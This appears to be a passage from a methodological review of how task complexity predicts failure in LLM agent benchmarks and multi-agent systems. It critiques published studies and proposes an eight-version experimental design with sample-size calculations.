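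In failed conversations, agents tended to invent facts, fail to ask their partner for missing facts, answer without combining the two parts, or accept an answer without checking it. Telling agents to avoid these four mistakes closed a substantial part of the gap, so some of it depends on the scaffold and not on the task.

Sun and colleagues also predicted the relative loss on held-out puzzles from features of the conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But evaluators can measure those features only after the agents have talked. The type of puzzle is a cruder predictor, but they know it in advance.

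### VitaBench: three kinds of complexity

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tests agents on errands for a simulated user, such as ordering food, buying services from local shops and arranging travel. Of its 400 tasks, 300 stay within one of these areas and 100 involve more than one. GPT-4.1 plays the user, who mentions requirements gradually and reveals some only if asked. For instance, the agent can find out what the user doesn't eat only by asking or by working it out from past orders.

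The Meituan team drew on Liu and Li's review to distinguish three kinds of complexity:

- Reasoning complexity is how much information the agent has to find and combine. The team count the reasoning points in each task and the size of the search space.
- Tool complexity comes from a graph of the available tools, with a link wherever one tool depends on another. The tool for changing an order, for example, depends on the tool for reading its details.
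- Interaction complexity comes from the user's traits, manner and changes of mind. The team give no number for it and study it by changing the user.

| | In-store | Delivery | Travel | Cross-scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, all models | 42.1% | 38.0% | 20.7% | 16.2% |
| Reasoning points per task | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Search space | 3,916 | 1,246 | 11,284 | 8,717 |
| Tools | 24 | 20 | 38 | 66 |
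| Links between tools | 68 | 50 | 309 | 512 |
| Share of possible links | 12.3% | 13.2% | 22.0% | 11.2% |

(With 66 tools there are 4,290 possible links, so 512 links should give 11.9%.)

The team report strong correlations between complexity and difficulty, but across only four groups of tasks. The number of reasoning points is the only measure that ranks all four correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in 24. The numbers of tools and links rank the two easiest groups in the wrong order, and the share of possible links is lowest for the hardest group.

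The tool graph also can't show which tasks in a group are harder, because they all share the same set of tools. An errand that needs three of the 66 tools gets the same score as one that needs thirty. The paper defines a measure of how many of the tools a task uses, but leaves it out of this comparison.

The number of reasoning points alone could account for most of the differences in success rates. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every item on a checklist, so each extra point is another chance to fail. If agents got each point right 85.5% of the time, independently of the others, they would succeed at 42%, 31%, 22% and 20% of the tasks in the four groups. The actual figures are 42%, 38%, 21% and 16%. The links between tools may therefore explain little of the differences, although cross-scenario tasks are somewhat harder than the calculation predicts.

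OpenAI's o3 scored highest on cross-scenario tasks, at 30.0%. It solved 61% of them at least once in four attempts but only 6% in all four. These scores date from autumn 2025, and the team posts newer results on the project's website, so the figures here are better evidence of which tasks are harder than of what agents can do now.

### A full user, a neutral user and no user

One study of interaction complexity tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini in three conditions. In the first, a full simulated user has requirements and a personality, for example an impatient or detail-oriented one. In the second, a neutral user has the same requirements but no personality. In the third, there is no user, and the agent gets all the requirements at the start.

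Personality made a fairly small difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and a larger one to GPT-4.1 mini. Removing the user helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. The two models had trouble with different parts of the interaction, so a single score for interaction complexity would hide that difference.

Removing the user also means that the agent no longer has to ask for hidden requirements or piece them together over a long conversation. Testing the agent with a user who volunteers every requirement, but only one at a time, would separate the effects of these two changes.

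The team's analysis of failures gives a different impression of how much the conversation matters. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 76 checklist items in the runs they examined. They attributed about 47 of these failures to reasoning, 16 to tool use, 6 to the agent's handling of the user, and 7 to the simulated user's own mistakes. Perhaps a long conversation makes the requirements harder to reason about, and the labels record only the faulty reasoning.

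### Depth and width: when should a group beat one agent?

An evaluator can also give a group of agents a task that one agent could do alone. Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to predict when this helps. They describe a task by its depth, the number of steps in sequence, and its width, the number of different skills each step needs.

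Suppose an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q. It then gets a step with w skills right with probability qʷ, and completes d steps with probability

one agent = (qʷ)ᵈ

In a group of N agents, a step goes right if at least one agent gets it right. A final agent then picks out the correct answer with probability r:

group = r × [1 − (1 − qʷ)ᴺ]ᵈ

The gain is the group's success rate divided by the single agent's, minus 1. Tang and colleagues prove that wherever the group does better, the gain rises with both depth and width. It levels off as width increases but grows without limit as depth increases. (Their proof applies r at every step instead of once, which changes the level of the ceiling but not the pattern.)

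The contrast between depth and width depends on a strong assumption. The formula lets the group combine a correct first step from one agent with a correct second step from another. If each agent instead submits a complete answer and the final agent chooses among them, the formula becomes

group = r × [1 − (1 − qʷᵈ)ᴺ]

Depth and width now matter only through their product, and the group's success rate is at most r × N times the single agent's. The table shows both versions for three agents, with q and r both set to 95%.

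| Steps | Skills per step | One agent | Group that combines correct steps | Group that picks a whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 66% | 95% | 91% |
| 8 | 2 | 44% | 94% | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 44% | 93% | 78% |
| 40 | 2 | 2% | 92% | 5% |
| 4 | 20 | 2% | 28% | 5% |

On the 40-step task, the group succeeds 92% of the time under one assumption and 5% under the other. The success rate of a real debate is probably between these, since the agents read one another's reasoning and can adopt a correct step.

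Tang and colleagues tested their predictions using only Qwen-2.5-32B, in groups of four to six agents that debated before one wrote the final answer. The first test used 900 arithmetic problems built as trees of operations. Depth was the number of levels and width was the number of branches at each operation, and both ranged from 2 to 4. In the second test, the agents wrote a text of 4 to 20 sentences that had to include as many keywords as sentences. Depth was the number of sentences, and width was how evenly the keywords were spread across occupations such as farming and law.

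The group's advantage over the single agent grew with depth and width in both tests, and depth had the larger effect. In the writing test, the group and the single agent wrote texts of about the same quality, but the single agent left out required keywords more often.

The larger effect of depth may be partly due to the extra work it adds. A full tree with two levels of operations and two branches at each has 3 operations. Going to four levels raises this to 15, while going to four branches raises it only to 5. In the writing test, each extra sentence also came with an extra keyword. The groups also used far more computation than the single agent, so some of their advantage could come from making several attempts.

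*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers another explanation for why groups might help with wide tasks, which have many independent branches. In the paper's model, if one agent works through every branch in the same growing context, its extra errors grow with the square of the number of branches. If each branch gets a fresh context, the extra errors grow only linearly. But a single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between branches.

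### Which agent tasks gain from more agents?

Tang and colleagues leave out the overhead of coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) account for it in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and groups the same total budget. They tested up to nine models on each of six benchmarks, with four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents don't communicate. In decentralised groups, they debate. Centralised groups have a lead agent that directs and checks the others, and hybrid groups add direct messages between those other agents.

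| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +81% | +57% | 0.407 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +9% | −35% | 0.839 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% | 0.000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | 0.414 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −2% | −15% | 0.255 |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% | 0.419 |

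Groups of agents did well on financial questions because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

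The complexity score doesn't distinguish these two cases, since it is almost the same for the benchmark where groups gained most and the one where they lost most. Kim and colleagues suggest that groups help below a score of about 0.40 and do harm above it, but groups gained on Finance Agent, which is above this threshold, and lost on SWE-bench Verified, which is below it. The score predicts these results poorly even though Kim and colleagues based it partly on how much groups had lost on each benchmark, which makes using it as a predictor circular.

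Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adding agents depends on whether parts of the task can be done separately. The dependency graph from Wood's model could measure this in advance. In the flight task, for example, the longest chain of dependent acts contains five of the seven, so a second agent would have little to do. Kim and colleagues don't count dependencies this way, so the idea is untested on their benchmarks.

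Their preferred predictor is the single agent's success rate. They report that extra agents stop helping once one agent solves about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust finding. But the regression term for this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once they account for having only six benchmarks. The term that stays significant shows only that benchmarks that are easy for one agent are also easy for groups. WorkBench is also an exception to the 45% threshold, since debating groups gained 6% even though single agents already solved 63% of its tasks.

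The full 20-parameter regression explained 37% of the variance in held-out results. A four-parameter version, based on the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%. The full version picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. For each of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid group would do best.

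These results seem to contradict the depth and width framework, which predicts that groups help most on long sequences. In PlanCraft, even groups that debated did 42% worse than a single agent. The equal budget probably explains part of the difference, because every message between agents used tokens that a single agent could use for the task. Choosing the best of several written answers is also easier than agreeing on each action in a game. A group's advantage therefore depends on its budget and working method as well as the task. This may be why Almaatouq and colleagues' finding that human teams do relatively better on complex problems doesn't apply directly to agents. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that automatically designed groups consistently do worse than single agents and cost more.

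### The floor effect: about 6% at every difficulty level

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game that varies how closely agents have to work together. In a handover, one agent starts a job, such as mining a rock, and another has to finish it within a short time. In a synchronous task, the agents have to act on the same target in the same step. Wood's model would count one dependency in either case, although only the handover lets the second agent act later than the first.

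One setting controls the difficulty without changing the map. At higher difficulty, more jobs require the whole team, agents have less time for handovers, and they are worse at jobs outside their speciality. An agent working outside its speciality succeeds 70% of the time on Easy, 40% on Medium and 10% on Hard.

| Share of the maximum reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
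| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 21.4% | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Scripted team that can see the whole game | 31.1% | 28.3% | 11.4% |

Raising the setting makes the game harder, since the trained agents and the scripted team did worse as it rose. The setting doesn't predict the average language model's performance because of a floor effect. The models already fail almost everywhere, so their performance can't drop much further when the game gets harder.

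The IRT formula shows how this happens. On tasks with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, an agent with an ability of 1 succeeds 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, a drop of 46 percentage points. An agent with an ability of −3 succeeds 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.7% of the time, a drop of only 4 points.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the second agent's success rate still falls by a factor of seven, while the average in ALEM doesn't fall at all. The models' scores seem to come mostly from basic achievements that they can reach at any setting. Most models rarely reached the later achievements, where the stronger agents' scores fell. The average also includes some scores that rose, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's, which went from 3.5% on Easy to 7.3% on Hard.

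A low correlation between complexity and success can mean that the agents are too weak for the test rather than that the complexity measure is wrong. Testing a few stronger performers, even scripted ones, can show which explanation is right.

ALEM also shows that doing one's own work well is different from coordinating it with others' work. On Hard, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% of the reward for coordination. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the agents from sending messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. They also tested six teams of mixed models, all of which coordinated worse than the same models did in single-model teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The game's rules were the same for every team, so a complexity rating based on the task alone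 would miss this difference.

### Complexity created by dividing the work

The way a group divides a task can also create problems that a single agent wouldn't have. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from Django, the web framework. The task is to remove an outdated argument from a component called Signal. One agent changes Signal, then three others update the code that uses it, each in a different part of the codebase.

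Every agent succeeds at its part, but the combined result is wrong for two reasons. Two of the agents edit the same test file, and one version replaces part of the other, so some tests no longer check what they should. The first agent also deletes a stored value that another agent's debugging code still reads. The plan puts these two agents in the right order but omits the fact that the second one needs the value.

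The conflict over the test file exists only because two agents edit it at once. A single agent would make one change and then the other. The debugging code, by contrast, depended on the missing value before the work was divided. Dividing the work separated the agent that deleted the value from the one that needed it.

Mraz and colleagues ran this task in several ways, with Claude models as the agents. Doing the parts one after another gave a correct result. Running them in parallel, in the planned order, took about 40% less time but broke the code. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the dependencies it had missed. The repaired plan gave a correct result and took about 19% less time than doing the parts in sequence (a speedup of 1.23 times). So roughly half of the time saved by working in parallel had come from ignoring dependencies.

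Not every conflict leads to failure. On an easier task with detailed instructions, agents repaired one another's earlier mistakes even without coordination, and finished up to 2.4 times as fast.

Wood's score for the original job would not reflect the conflict over the test file, because that conflict depends on which agent does what. If one agent updated both parts of the codebase that share the file, the conflict would disappear. Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything that each agent reads and writes. Two parts of a job conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. An evaluator could count the conflicts that a plan leaves unordered and report the number alongside the task's own complexity. The Django plan has one such conflict, over the shared test file. The count would not include the deleted value, because the plan put those two agents in order. The evaluator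 would therefore also need to check whether each agent's changes leave the others with what they need.

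## Building an evaluation from a taxonomy: a worked design

Two studies from 2026 used Wood's model and related models to deliberately make tasks more complex. Neither tested whether agents then failed more often, but both show what such a test would have to get right.

### Raising human workload

In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can predict how demanding people will find a task. They used three computer tasks and increased a different one of Wood's dimensions in each.

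| Task | Dimension raised | Main changes | Workload before | Workload after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email from an attached guide | component | the guide contains more details, including instructions for other roles | 288 | 318 |
| Buy items on a website | coordinative | shoppers must switch to a bundle if single items sell out, and must sign up before they can check out | 122 | 158 |
| Solve a mystery with a chatbot | dynamic | file IDs keep changing, and adverts appear every few turns | 277 | 345 |

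The workload figures are NASA-TLX questionnaire totals, which can range from 0 to 600. Each of the 162 people did one kind of task in every condition, and the order of the conditions varied. All three increases were statistically significant.

The increases can't show which dimension matters most, because each one belongs to a different task. The changes also affected more than their intended dimension. In the published example, the more complex email guide is about twice as long as the simpler one. Shoppers on the harder website also had to perform an extra act, verifying an address. The adverts, like the spam emails in *Gaia2*, are closer to a distraction than to dynamic complexity.

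Kuo and colleagues measured workload rather than failure. They also excluded people who bought the wrong items in more than one of the three website conditions. This exclusion is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it could also remove people who failed because the task was complex.

A third condition made each task harder by presenting it badly, for example as long, unformatted text. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro identified both kinds of change as adding to people's workload, but they often disagreed with people about which adds more. On the website, people found the bad presentation more demanding, while the agents gave higher scores to the added dependencies. In the email task, the agents' explanations didn't mention the larger number of acts. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about relying on a language model alone to rate component complexity.

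### Generating scenarios to order

*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* describes a pipeline that writes business problems at three levels of complexity. The prompt sets the number of analytical steps and pieces of data for each level. Software then scores the problems using ideas from Wood, Campbell, Liu and Li, and Sweller.

The 4,238 accepted scenarios had average scores of 16.5, 30.0 and 43.5 at the three levels, and the intended level explained 59% of the variance in scores. When five language models scored the same scenarios, the agreement between their scores was 0.997, where 1 is perfect, but this figure covers only the 44 scenarios for which all five gave usable ratings.

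Some of the separation between levels comes from the design itself, because the prompt calls for more steps at higher levels and the pipeline rejects scenarios that meet too few of the requirements for their level. The scores also correlated with word count at 0.91, and at 0.86 after the researchers controlled for the intended level, so a scenario's score may measure little more than its length. Wood's part of the score accounted for only 8% of the variance in the total.

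No person or agent attempted the scenarios in the study, so nobody knows whether the complex ones are harder. High agreement between raters doesn't settle this, since five raters could agree perfectly about something other than difficulty, such as which text is longer.

### Eight versions of the flight task

A better experiment would change all three dimensions within the same task, keep the length constant and measure failure. The design below is illustrative, and nobody has run it.

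The design starts from the version of the Madrid task in which the only affordable flight goes through Barcelona. That version has 8 acts, 19 cues and 8 dependencies. The user also wants six facts from the company directory for an expenses form. Each lookup adds one act and two cues: which entry to open and which field to read. The simplest version therefore has 14 acts, 31 cues and 8 dependencies.

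| Dimension | Low | High | Increase in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | the request lists six colleagues' new phone numbers and mentions that the contacts are already up to date | the agent has to enter the six numbers | 12 cues |
| Coordinative | the request names all six directory entries | the request names the first entry, and each entry leads to the next | 5 dependencies |
| Dynamic | the direct flight costs £290 from the start | the direct flight costs £210 until the agent reaches the payment page, then £290 | 5 points |

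Combining low and high levels of component, coordinative and dynamic complexity gives eight versions of the task. The component score is 31 or 43, the coordinative score is 8 or 13, and the dynamic score is 0 or 5. The first two scores count everything the agent must do by the end, so that a change halfway through affects only the third. With Wood's usual weights and a weight of 1 for dynamic complexity, the total ranges from 47 to 74.

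Every request includes the phone numbers, so the requests are about the same length. All versions use the same tools, website and directory, so none requires special knowledge. The agent must report all six directory facts in every version, because if the chain version asked only for the last fact, the checker would mark one answer there and six in the other.

Two problems remain. First, Gupta and colleagues found that irrelevant text can lower scores, so phone numbers that the agent doesn't need could make the low versions harder and hide part of the effect of component complexity. A ninth version without the phone numbers would show how much this matters. Second, the agent has to search and choose again after the fare rises, which takes at least two extra calls. The analysis should therefore include the minimum number of calls as well as the three scores.

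One flight task can't represent agent work in general. The evaluator would need many families of tasks, such as moving a hospital appointment or replacing a cancelled order, each with the same eight versions. Software could write some of these tasks. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a generator for airline customer service tasks that picks a sequence of actions and then writes a matching request. The generator in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) lets users set the complexity of the environment, the task and the workflow separately.

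### Scoring the tasks

Two people should independently score every task from its reference solution, using written rules. They shouldn't know which version of the task they are scoring or how agents performed on it. The evaluator should report the scorers' agreement before any discussion, separately for each dimension, because overall agreement could be high even if they disagreed about dependencies.

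The raters can also check that each change did what it was supposed to. If two versions of a task are meant to differ only by 12 cues, but both raters find three new dependencies, the evaluator should repair the task before running any agents.

The agent must stay the same across the eight versions, including the model, the scaffold, the tools and the company that serves the model. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, notes that providers may handle instructions and context differently even when they advertise the same model.

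### Do the dimensions make each other worse?

The analysis can use the IRT formula, with each task's difficulty built from its version:

difficulty = family + a₁C + a₂K + a₃D + a₄CK + a₅CD + a₆KD + a₇CKD

C, K and D stand for component, coordinative and dynamic complexity. Each is 1 when that dimension is high and 0 when it is low. "Family" is the difficulty of the simplest version in that family. If a₄ is positive, extra acts and extra dependencies together add more difficulty than the sum of their separate effects.

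The evaluator has to choose the scale before looking at the results. With the 80% and 60% success rates from the ToolLoad-Bench example, multiplying the two effects gives a predicted success rate of 45% when both dimensions are high, but the IRT formula without interactions gives only 36%. A result of 40% would therefore look like a harmful interaction on the multiplicative scale and a helpful one on the IRT scale.

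*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth testing every combination. The researchers varied five parts of an agent's setup, including the model, the time limit and how much help the instructions gave. They tested 432 combinations on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs of each combination. With more time, both the largest model and the smaller ones submitted more answers, but the largest model scored better while the smaller models' average scores fell. An experiment with only one size of model would have missed this difference. The study did not vary the complexity of the task, but its 8,640 runs show that an experiment of this size is practical.

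They also found that about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same setup, even after they excluded attempts that scored little better than a trivial answer. A single run of each version would therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty.

### How many runs?

Suppose raising one dimension reduces the success rate from 50% to 35%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is

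n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average, 0.425. This gives (1.370 + 0.580)² / 0.0225, or roughly 170 runs per condition. Smaller effects need far more. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,565 runs per condition.

These runs would have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task aren't. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study people in groups. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses* used this formula and arrived at 93 nurses per group, then raised the number to 163 because nurses in the same hospital tend to resemble one another. The correction multiplies the sample by

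1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models 64 times on each *GAIA* question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and level. With a correlation of 0.5, the requirements for each condition are:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Different tasks |
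|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 2 | 255 | 128 |
| 4 | 425 | 107 |
| 8 | 765 | 96 |
| 16 | 1,445 | 91 |

However many times each task is repeated, the evaluator still needs at least 85 different tasks. At the other extreme, 170 runs of a single task are worth only about two independent runs. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding repeats while new tasks are available, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude. (Their own formula for confidence intervals treats every run as independent, so it would make the intervals too narrow.)

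The eight-version design needs fewer families than the table suggests, because it compares versions within each family. If flight tasks are generally easier than hospital tasks, that difference affects the low and high versions equally and cancels out. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.5, this time between runs from the same family. If raising a dimension lowers success by 15 percentage points in every family, about 22 families are enough, with one run of each version. If the drop varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 36 are needed.

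Detecting an interaction of 15 points takes about four times as many runs, because it involves comparing two differences, each less certain than an average. Forty families with four runs of each version, or 1,280 runs for each agent, should be enough under the same assumptions.

### A fair contest between predictors

The eight versions can show whether a dimension causes failures, but they can't fairly test which measure predicts failure best. The requests are all about the same length, so text length couldn't predict failure among them, even if it does on ordinary tasks. Comparing the measures therefore also requires a few hundred ordinary benchmark tasks with reference solutions, scored by the same two raters.

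The evaluation needs more than a few dozen tasks to estimate how strongly a predictor correlates with difficulty. If the rank correlation is 0.3 on 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.56. With 300 tasks, it narrows to about 0.19 to 0.40.

Wood's three scores would compete against five rivals:

- the length of the task's text
- the number of steps in the reference solution
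- human completion time, with similar people timed on every task
- the benchmark authors' difficulty labels
- automated ratings, both the fifteen features used by Ge and colleagues and a single rating of overall difficulty from the same model.

Author labels based on expected steps may be a weak baseline. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between labels based on the expected number of tool calls and the number agents made. But labels based on judgement might do better, and the comparison should include whatever labels the benchmarks already have.

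The evaluator would fit each predictor's weights on some families and test them on others. All versions of a task must stay on the same side of the split, or a predictor could learn how hard the flight task is from one version and use that to predict the difficulty of the other seven. A second test would keep the weights fixed and apply them to models released after the fitting. The evaluator could estimate the new models' abilities from their results on the families used for fitting, so that the test measures only how well the predictor ranks the hidden tasks.

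The main measure should be the rank correlation within each benchmark, because a predictor can raise its overall AUC by separating strong agents from weak ones. The evaluator should also name the most important comparison in advance, because six predictors make 15 pairs and some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

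The most useful comparison is probably whether Wood's scores improve a prediction that already uses all five rivals. If they do, they contain information that the others lack. Each possible result would support a different conclusion:

| Result on hidden families and later models | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Wood's scores beat every rival | using the taxonomy to predict difficulty |
| Wood's scores lose to a rival but improve the combined prediction | using the taxonomy alongside other measures |
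| Step count predicts as well as Wood's scores | counting steps and ignoring cues, dependencies and change |
| Text length predicts as well | the view that complexity scores mostly reflect longer descriptions |
| Human time predicts as well | using the taxonomy only where nobody has timed the tasks |
| One automated rating predicts as well | asking a model, which is much cheaper than two human raters |
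| Author labels predict as well | keeping the labels that benchmarks already have |
| Wood's scores win on the original models but not on later ones | refitting the weights for each generation of models |

The two parts of the experiment could also give different results. A longer chain of dependencies might clearly cause failures in the eight-version tasks, while the coordinative score doesn't improve predictions of failure on ordinary tasks. This could happen if ordinary tasks differ little in their dependencies, or if raters can't count dependencies reliably in less tidy work. The score would then be useful for designing hard tasks but not for predicting which existing tasks are hard.

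An agent that fails or solves nearly every task wouldn't provide evidence for either side, as the floor effect in ALEM showed. A small pilot could find task families in which agents usually solve the simplest version and only occasionally solve the most complex one. The pilot should use agents that won't take part in the final test, because choosing families by the tested agents' own results would exaggerate the drop in success between those versions, as may have happened in HORIZON.
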